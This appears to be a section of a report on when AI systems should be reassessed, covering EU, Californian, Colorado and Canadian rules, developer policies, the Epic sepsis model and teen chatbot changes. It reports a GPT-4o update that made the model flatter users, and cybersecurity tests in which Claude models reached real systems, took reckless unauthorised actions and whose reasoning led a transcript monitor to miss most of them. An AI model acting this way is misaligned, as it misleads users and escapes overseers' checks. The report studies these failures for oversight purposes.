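- The model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or its affordances (what its surroundings let it do) have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more computing at run time.
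- The model's use, or the way companies build it into systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Something else suggests that the assessment is materially inaccurate, such as better evaluation methods or evidence that the old tests don't reflect real use.

This list covers far more than the one-third rule. It includes new tools and extra run-time computing, neither of which requires training. It also includes changes that *will* happen, so a developer can't wait for the effects of a planned change to appear. Before putting a deliberately changed model on the market, the developer must complete both the full risk assessment and the updated report. For any other change, such as a prompting trick that users discover, the developer gets "a reasonable amount of time". Reports on the most capable models usually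 also need an update every six months.

Whether a change calls for reassessment depends on the word "materially", and the developer is the first to judge what it covers. The Code limits this discretion a little by requiring lighter tests at set trigger points, which can show that a full assessment is necessary. Developers choose the trigger points and must justify them in their frameworks. They can define them by time, training compute, run-time compute, development stage, who has access, or what the model can do.

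METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has drafted what such a list might look like for an imaginary developer. The developer would run lighter tests:

- each time effective compute doubles (effective compute is training compute adjusted for more efficient methods)
- after each phase of further training
- before more teams get access to the model, or the model gets new tools
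- before the model runs significant internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

Several of these triggers apply before a change takes effect, when testing is most useful. METR doesn't present the draft as a recommendation and leaves a blank where the developer has to justify its choices. Justifying them is the difficult part, since nobody has shown that doubling is a better interval than tripling.

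### California and the developers' own policies

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. This works quite differently from the EU's rule on substantial modification because SB 53 doesn't define the term. Instead, it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two developers could therefore make the same change and only one would have to report it, but the attorney general can hold each developer to its published rule.

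The law also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it through updates.

The developers' own policies have moved away from numbers. The table shows an earlier and a later version of each.

| Developer | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective compute more than doubles, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (December 2023) | A change in deployment makes earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable, or an incremental update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability (April 2025) |
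| Google DeepMind | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning (May 2024) | A later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better (September 2025) |
| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation (October 2024) | A risk report every three to six months, and an account of how the analysis changes when a significantly more capable model comes out (February 2026) |

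An advantage of the early numbers was that anyone inside the company could check them. But they differed between companies. A fivefold increase in effective compute would have triggered new tests at OpenAI and Anthropic but not, by itself, at Google DeepMind. There was little evidence for any of the three multiples.

The later wording fits the risks better. OpenAI's version, for example, covers significant new features and allowing customers to fine-tune a model, which a trigger based on a compute multiple would not cover. But someone has to decide whether a gain is "meaningful" or "unexpectedly large", often shortly before a planned release and with colleagues waiting. A developer also can't know that a gain was unexpected without testing, so these triggers work only if it runs lightweight tests after every update.

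Time-based triggers avoid the argument about whether a change was big enough. They also catch changes that accumulate slowly, including outsiders' progress in getting more out of an unchanged model. Their weakness is that a lot can change in three months. They work best as a supplement to triggers based on changes, which is roughly how both the Code and Anthropic's policy use them.

### What the changelogs show

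The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, reviewed 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk and that only 4.8% focused on improving safety or security. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* summarises the results.

The 61.1% covers types of update that could raise risk, such as new features, greater capabilities or wider availability, whether or not they turned out to be harmful. Launching the Gemini app on iPhones, for example, falls into one of these categories. The 4.8% doesn't show that developers neglected safety in the rest, because changelogs are partly advertising and may leave out tests and fixes that customers wouldn't notice. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the study probably calculated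 them from a different total.

Updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate than their first releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. A customer who had tested only the first release would have had noticeably outdated results. The data end in January 2025, and developers have since changed how they train and release models, so today's proportions may be quite different.

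The Future Society proposes matching the scrutiny to the type of update. New capabilities, features and platforms would trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and developer tools would get a simpler assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety updates. This is a sensible starting point, but it requires the developer to know which type of update it has made before assessing it.

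OpenAI got this wrong with an update to GPT-4o that it released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* repeats CNN's report of an exchange in which ChatGPT told a user "I am so proud of you" after the user described having stopped taking medication and gone through a "spiritual awakening journey".

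OpenAI later explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the signal probably rewarded flattery. The update did well in the standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update.

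The update added no tools or new platforms, so under The Future Society's scheme it could easily have counted as a minor improvement. The legal triggers might not have applied either, even if they had been in force. ChatGPT is not generally a high-risk system under the AI Act, SB 53 deals with catastrophes, and a change in propensities requires a new Model Report only if it undermines the case for accepting a systemic risk. The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, but no rule required the company to take it into account. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements looked good.

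## New users, new purposes and new settings

The rules on technical changes apply when somebody alters the software, so they did not apply when the gym lowered its minimum age but left its chatbot unchanged. The people who make changes like this often work in sales, HR or membership, and may not realise that they are affecting an AI system.

### Why the same system can do worse

A new language or region can make an unchanged system less reliable. If the gym chain expands into Poland, a filter built around English phrases for dangerous diets may miss Polish ones, and advice that was right at home may give the wrong emergency number. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives the example of a medical system trained in large city hospitals that may not work as intended in small rural ones, where staff have different training and enter data differently. The people a system affects can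 also change while its users stay the same. For example, recruiters may start using the ranking software for a new warehouse near a university, where most applicants are students with very short CVs.

Even if a system treats every individual as it did before, its alerts can become less trustworthy. Suppose a tool flags patients who may have a certain disease. It has a sensitivity of 0.80, meaning that it flags 80% of the people who have the disease, and a specificity of 0.90, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 90% of those who don't. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), also depends on the prevalence p, the share of patients who have the disease:

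PPV = 0.80p / (0.80p + 0.10(1 − p))

In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the tool gives 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 67% of its alerts are correct. In a general practice where 5% have it, the tool gives 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 30% are correct. A doctor who moves from the clinic to the practice and trusts the alerts as much as before will send many healthy people for further tests.

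Averages can hide a different problem. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer to 5% of its users' questions. A new group then joins and makes up 5% of users, and the chatbot gets 20% of their questions wrong. If everyone asks equally often, the overall error rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

A random sample of 400 answers would then contain about 23 errors instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the chatbot got all of the new group's questions wrong, the overall error rate would reach only 9.75%, so an alarm set at 10% would probably not go off.

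### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Random guessing would score 0.5.

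The Michigan study can't show how much of the gap came from Michigan's patients, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also measured different things. Malcom explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after treatment had begun. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients.

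A later study of the same model in nine hospitals gives better evidence about settings. According to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 for the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 for the two where fewer than 5% did. The review's pooled AUROC for the model was 0.65, but only two of the eleven sites came within 0.02 of that.

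The patients can also change within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain the higher share. The total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate. Even accurate alerts might have prompted the wrong response, since many hospitals had designed their procedures for bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

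Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can adapt to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, all of which had adapted it. The second version did better than the first at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Its performance still varied considerably between sites. The table compares them at the score that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

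| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The calculation of the disease tool's PPV assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but here they varied. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, which by itself should have made its alerts less reliable, but it had so few false alarms that a larger share of its alerts were correct. A hospital therefore can't calculate its PPV from its own sepsis rate and another hospital's test results. It also can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold, since a threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of cases at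 Michigan.

The speed of a hospital's laboratory matters too. The second version is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

The model's performance also varies sharply with patients' age. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local adaptation, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69. Among patients without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged 32% of those over 69, compared with 12% overall and under 1% of those younger than 34. Local adaptation might narrow the difference, but a hospital that had tried the model mainly on young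 adults would have had no warning of how much worse it would perform on a ward for the elderly.

A new purpose can have a similar effect. In the four-system study, staff would have had to respond to 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at some point during the stay, and 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours. The score might therefore be good enough for putting patients on a watch list but a poor reason to call a doctor to the bedside.

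### Chatbots and teenagers

Chatbot companies have recently had to reassess products that teenagers were already using. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and the restriction took effect on 25 November. Nolan (2025) reported that the announcement followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. Australia's eSafety Commissioner describes a separate teen version with restricted chat and a two-hour daily limit. Character.AI also introduced age checks. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban but there were questions about how the company would verify ages.

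OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but changed how it should treat them. In December 2025, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the document that sets out how its models should behave, because teenagers have "different developmental needs than adults" (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would estimate which accounts probably belong to minors (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). According to TestingCatalog, those accounts got tighter limits on subjects including self-harm, violent role play and unhealthy dieting. In August, OpenAI announced a separate version for teenagers (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system judges them to be under 18.

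OpenAI first changed the standard for a good answer, then started estimating which users the new standard applied to, and later gave those users their own version. The gym chatbot firm would need to take the first two steps in the same order, because it can't test answers to teenagers until it has decided what a good answer to a teenager is. Character.AI's decision was simpler. If a company can't show that a feature is safe for a group, it can withdraw the feature from that group, provided it can tell who belongs to the group.

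In both cases, the teenagers were already users. The change was mostly in what the companies knew about them, or were willing to act on. A reassessment trigger that depends on somebody announcing a new user group would have missed them.

### When a new purpose makes the customer a provider

A system's intended purpose matters a great deal under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it depends on everything the provider says about the system, including in its sales material. A salesperson who tells a retailer that the warehouse ranking software is "great for managers too" may therefore have widened its intended purpose without arranging for it to be tested on managers.

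Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a substantial modification to it, or gives a system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Substantial modifications include unplanned changes to the purpose for which the original provider assessed the system. From December 2027, a customer who does any of these things with recruitment software will take on the original provider's obligations, including the technical file and the conformity assessment.

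The retailer in CERRE's hiring example bought its software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the main version, the HR department also starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used in training or validation, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Because promotion is a separate use on the Act's list and the data and the feature are new, CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

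In a variant, the retailer leaves the data and features unchanged but uses the software for all the jobs it advertises. This broader purpose is still recruitment, so it falls under the same item on the list, and CERRE finds the legal answer unclear. In practice, the retailer needs new tests whether or not the law requires them, because tests on applicants for shop jobs provide little evidence of how the software ranks accountants.

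General assistants are harder to classify because they have no assessed purpose to compare with the new one. According to CERRE, a company clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it connects an assistant to a template that takes in a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. Another company might give the assistant to all its employees, and its HR staff might use it to summarise CVs. Some of them also ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees, but they still do the ranking themselves. CERRE can't say whether this company has become a provider too. Treating it as one would turn many ordinary employers into providers, but exempting it would let an employer avoid the rules by having a recruiter copy the assistant's comparison into a list.

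The Commission's draft suggests that the duties may sometimes fall on the assistant's supplier instead. If a supplier presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude them if the supplier's examples or marketing promote them. On this reading the assistant may already have been high-risk when the employer bought it, and the employer wouldn't have changed its purpose by using it in recruitment. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

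An assistant that acts on its own might also take on a new purpose without anyone choosing it. If asked to "sort out the backlog in HR", for example, it might start screening applicants. CERRE notes that Article 25 fits such cases badly, because it rests on the assumption that somebody decided to change the purpose.

None of this would have affected the gym, because fitness advice is probably outside the high-risk list whether the member is 14 or 40.

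### Rules in Canada, Colorado and criminal justice

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before they put a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Departments must review it on a schedule and also when the system's functionality or scope changes. If an immigration office extended a tool for sorting tourists' visa applications to students' applications, it would have to go through the questions again because the scope would be wider, even if the software stayed the same. The rule directly covers new populations and purposes, but updating the questionnaire does not itself test the system again, and the directive doesn't bind private companies.

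Colorado has repealed its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to repeat their impact assessments every year and after substantial modifications. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops the impact assessments. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

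The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that materially alters what the system is intended, advertised, configured or contracted to do. Retraining a system without changing its use doesn't count, though it may be a "material update". Developers must notify deployers (the companies that use their systems) within a reasonable time of substantial modifications, material updates, and changes to the intended use or known limitations. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. The provisions on developers' documentation and deployers' records don't require retesting.

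The Colorado law is clearer than the EU's about the HR assistant. It doesn't cover a tool that summarises or organises CVs for a person to read, unless the tool produces a score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the decision. The law therefore applies once the assistant ranks the candidates and the recruiter relies on the ranking.

But it may leave a gap when an employer adapts a general assistant for its own hiring. The assistant's maker doesn't count as a developer if an unaffiliated company has modified the system in a way that changes its use. The employer doesn't count as a developer either if it keeps the modified system for internal purposes. So it seems nobody would have to write the documentation required of developers. The employer would still have to tell applicants that it uses the technology, explain the technology's role within 30 days of rejecting someone,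 and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

The Council on Criminal Justice's framework has the bluntest rule, calling for "a new, full assessment" whenever an agency applies a system to new use cases or new populations. This leaves little room for dispute, but an agency that extends a tool from one county to the next would have to repeat the whole assessment, including tests that the move can't have affected. That gives the agency a reason to claim that the move involves no new use case or population.

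### Finding out that something has changed

All these rules depend on somebody noticing the change, and suppliers often learn of it late. CERRE finds that the AI Act does not directly require companies to tell the original provider when they change a system's purpose. A supplier whose assistant reaches thousands of customers through a developer interface may be unable to monitor how they all use it.

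Inside one organisation, the simplest method is to approve uses as well as systems. The approval states who will use the system, whom it affects, in which languages and countries, and for which decisions. Anyone who wants to use the system in another way has to ask first. If the retailer's approval is for "applicants for entry-level shop jobs", an HR manager can see that it doesn't cover ranking accountants. Approvals work less well for a general assistant, because employees keep finding new uses and few will ask for approval before trying one, such as pasting in a CV.

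Suppliers can ask their customers for the same information in a declaration when the contract starts and at each renewal. The chatbot firm could have required the gym chain to state its minimum age and to report any change before it took effect. The chain would then have had to report lowering the age from 18 to 13, and the firm would have learned about the teenagers before they started asking the chatbot questions. A declaration may still be inaccurate if the person who signs it doesn't know how the system is used, and a head office may not know what its branches do.

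Usage data can reveal changes in use that nobody declared. The language of a conversation is easy to record, and if the number of questions in Polish jumps, the firm knows it needs to test the system in Polish. Purposes are harder to detect. An employer could search its staff's prompts for words like "candidate" and "shortlist", but that means reading what employees write, some of which will be private. Counting topics without storing the text or the names is less intrusive and would usually be enough to prompt a question to HR.

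To find out whether a new group gets worse results, the firm needs results for that group alone. If the group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of 400 conversations will include only about 20 of theirs. Even if all 20 were good, the true error rate for the group could be as high as 14% at a 95% confidence level. The firm should therefore deliberately sample more of the group's conversations, which requires knowing who belongs to it.

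This knowledge has a cost in privacy, and people outside the group pay part of it. ChatGPT users whom OpenAI wrongly takes for minors can restore full access through a selfie check run by another company, Persona, according to TestingCatalog. The calculation for the disease tool applies here too. Suppose that 10% of accounts belong to minors, and that an age estimator catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 accounts it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of those flagged would have to show their faces to get back what they had before. (These rates are invented.)

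Companies can often use less personal data. The gym chain already knows its members' ages, so it could tell the chatbot firm only whether each member is under 18, instead of sharing dates of birth. Ethnicity is more difficult because an employer usually has no other reason to hold this information, and EU law restricts its use. The ranking company could ask some applicants to volunteer it for a test, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

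## Incidents, monitoring results and expiry dates as triggers

A better approval process could have caught the decision to lower the gym's minimum age. But accidents, rising error rates and new attacks found by researchers elsewhere don't begin with a company decision, so no one submits them for approval. Companies learn about them from incident reports, their own monitoring or outsiders, and sometimes only through a scheduled review.

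### Serious incidents and near misses

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In the European Commission's Code of Practice, a near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

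Signatories whose models have systemic risk must send the AI Office an initial report, normally by these deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

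The time limit starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Companies have five times as long to report a death as a disrupted power grid, presumably because a power failure or a break-in can keep spreading while officials wait to hear about it.

The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company can give the root cause later, in the updates due at least every four weeks or in the final report due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An incident is resolved once the company has acted to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so in a difficult case a company could send updates for a long time before it had to explain the incident fully.

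Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. The company reports patterns in them that seem connected to a serious incident, and a near miss can also be a reason to update the Model Report. In both cases, the company needs to have recorded the near miss. The Code's recitals point out that information about what led to an incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it hears of the incident.

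Most AI failures fall far below these thresholds. A wrongly paid refund, for example, doesn't count as serious harm to property, so the company running the refund agent needs its own triggers.

### From the report to the register

Suppose that on day 12 of the refund agent's pilot, an accounts clerk finds a refund of €1,400, although the limit is €500. The head of customer support, who owns the risk, stops the agent from paying refunds and allows it only to recommend them. She also suspends the routine deletion of logs. The logs show that the authorisation service was overloaded and didn't respond, and that the payment system treated the missing response as approval.

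The register's existing entry for over-limit refunds contains two company claims that need another look. The first, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, is now Refuted. The second, that the authorisation service fails in at most 10% of forced attempts, goes back to Unresolved. One failure doesn't disprove it, but the service was running normally in all 60 test attempts, so they are little evidence of what happens when it is overloaded.

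Next, someone checks every refund the agent requested while the service was down. Three more went through unchecked but happened to be within the limit. These are near misses in the everyday sense, and they show that the fault wasn't a one-off.

The engineers change the payment system so that it refuses a refund when it gets no answer. An independent reviewer then repeats the forced attempts, switching off or overloading the service in some of them, and the finance director decides whether the pilot may resume. If the register had contained no matching entry, the company would have had to add one and ask what else was missing.

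Srivastava proposes a similar, still untested loop, in which an incident produces new test scenarios and invalidates the evidence it contradicts. Each evidence record would also list what it depends on, so if a second agent issued discount vouchers through the same authorisation service, a search for that service would also find the second agent's tests.

### Anthropic's second look at its own incidents

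A much larger example is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the cybersecurity tests in which its models gained access to real outside systems. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet.

The first review followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out nine days later and was based on a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts.

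That search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found another set with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and a second scan, using Claude, found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Reporting deadlines start only when the company finds out about an incident, so they don't help while it goes unnoticed.

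Anthropic also revised its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. Researchers then reran the models from points within the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. The researchers concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

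This difference matters for a risk register because a misconfigured test calls for a review of test environments, while a fault in the model's behaviour could affect other uses of the model too. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. But a separate case suggests that better isolation isn't a complete answer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online.

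The reassessment also covered newer models. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

Anthropic also checked its monitors. New ones that can stop a run caught the behaviour reliably. But an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the most serious incident, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning from it, it flagged about 50%. The model's insistence that nothing was real had apparently made the monitor less likely to flag its actions. This is a good argument for Srivastava's proposal that companies independently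 test whether their monitors work, because without such a test they can't tell whether a lack of alerts means that nothing went wrong or that the monitor is faulty.

Anthropic reviewed an old approval, its choice between two trained versions of Claude Mythos 5. It had released the version that employees found much more usable, although that version did slightly worse in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. The rejected version had received extra training in respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic now says that leaving out this training was a mistake. Learning this would have been hard without a record of both versions' scores and the reasons for the choice.

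Anthropic has since added pre-release tests of these behaviours, including an exercise with no solution among the permitted targets. It has also secured its test environments and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. But it found no single root cause, so it can't be certain that these changes address the underlying problem. The September findings are also Anthropic's own assessment. METR's investigation should provide a check on them, since its agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

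### Setting an alarm limit

Most systems never have a dramatic incident. Their errors become a little more common, and someone has to decide when a month with more errors than usual is due to something other than chance.

Suppose that staff review 500 randomly chosen cases from a support agent every month, and that its usual error rate is 4%, or 20 errors. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the rate exceeds the baseline by three standard errors. With a baseline p and a sample of n cases, the limit is

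p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96/500) ≈ 0.066

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the rate in a sample this size typically varies by chance. Here it is about 0.9 percentage points, so the limit is about 6.6%, and 34 errors set off the alarm.

If nothing has changed, this will happen in only about 0.2% of months, or once in nearly 40 years. But moderate problems can go unnoticed for a while. If the true error rate doubles to 8%, a monthly check has an 86% chance of catching it. If it rises to 6%, the chance is about one in four, so the company would take four months on average to notice a 50% increase in errors. With only 100 cases a month, the limit would be 9.9%, and the company would miss even more problems.

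Few companies watch only one number. They may track errors separately for different languages, topics and groups of customers. If a company runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

With monthly checks, staff would investigate false alarms in about eight months of the year and would probably soon stop taking alarms seriously. Allowing each check only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm would reduce the combined chance to about 5%, but real problems would take longer to detect. An easier solution is to review a second sample after a first alarm. Two independent checks at the 5% level will both give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time.

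### Late answers and harmless drift

Errors can't be counted until someone knows the right answers, which may take a long time. The warehouse might learn only after six months whether the people it hired are good at the job. An error rate calculated in December would then describe the rankings from June, and with 20,000 applicants a year, the software would have ranked about 10,000 more people in the meantime. The warehouse never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. Recruiters could judge a random sample of applications straight away, but that would measure only how often the software agrees with recruiters.

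Companies therefore also watch for drift, meaning a change over time in the data a system receives or in how those data relate to the right answer. Changes in the incoming data are visible immediately, but many are harmless. Every January, a gym's chatbot gets more questions about losing weight, and it may answer them as well as ever. With enough data, even trivial changes are statistically significant. If the share of conversations in Spanish rises from 10.0% one month to 10.5% the next, with 100,000 conversations in each month, the increase is very unlikely to be chance, but it hardly matters.

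The correct answers can also change while members' questions stay the same. If health authorities revise their advice on fasting, some of the chatbot's old answers become wrong. An alarm that monitors only the questions would not detect this.

An alarm about incoming data should usually lead to a quick review of some outputs, and the company should reopen the register entry only if those outputs have become worse. Srivastava wants monitoring to detect harmful effects as well as technical errors, early enough for a named owner to act before the harm exceeds what the company has agreed to tolerate.

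### When outsiders learn something new

Outside developments such as new attack methods, better evaluations or an incident involving another company's model can undermine old evidence. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to consider incidents involving models they assume to have much the same capabilities and tendencies.

Signatories to the Code must also normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They usually can't delay publication of the evaluators' results by more than 30 business days.

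A developer can skip part of the assessment of a new model by showing that the model is no riskier than a "safe reference model" that has already passed its own. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the skipped work. Six months seems generous, since the developer already knows that the comparison no longer holds.

In cybersecurity, a reassuring test result can quickly become outdated. AISI tests whether models can attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model later succeeded in 6 of 10, and AISI pointed out that big jumps in capability don't always require a new release.

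The institute then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

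AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, and nobody was actively defending the network. The results therefore don't show that a criminal with an ordinary subscription could break into a well-defended company.

Stronger models can undermine a risk register. Suppose a company had rated an AI-run break-in as unlikely because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in a similar test. That result stopped being reassuring once a stronger model existed. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the progress of these models as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations".

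No company can reassess everything after each such announcement, so it helps to write assumptions about the outside world into the register in a form that someone can check. "No available model can break into a hardened network unaided" is much easier to compare with AISI's results than "likelihood: low" is.

### Review dates

Some triggers need no event at all. Under the Code, a developer must update the Model Report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

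- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a safe reference model for every systemic risk that the developer has identified.

The first exception is the most questionable because it removes the fixed date for unchanged models, even though a scheduled review can still reveal their risks. The developer must still act on new evidence about such a model, but has to notice it without a scheduled review.

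The Code's annual assessment of a company's Safety and Security Framework has no such exception. It covers whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, so it can reveal neglected duties as well as new risks.

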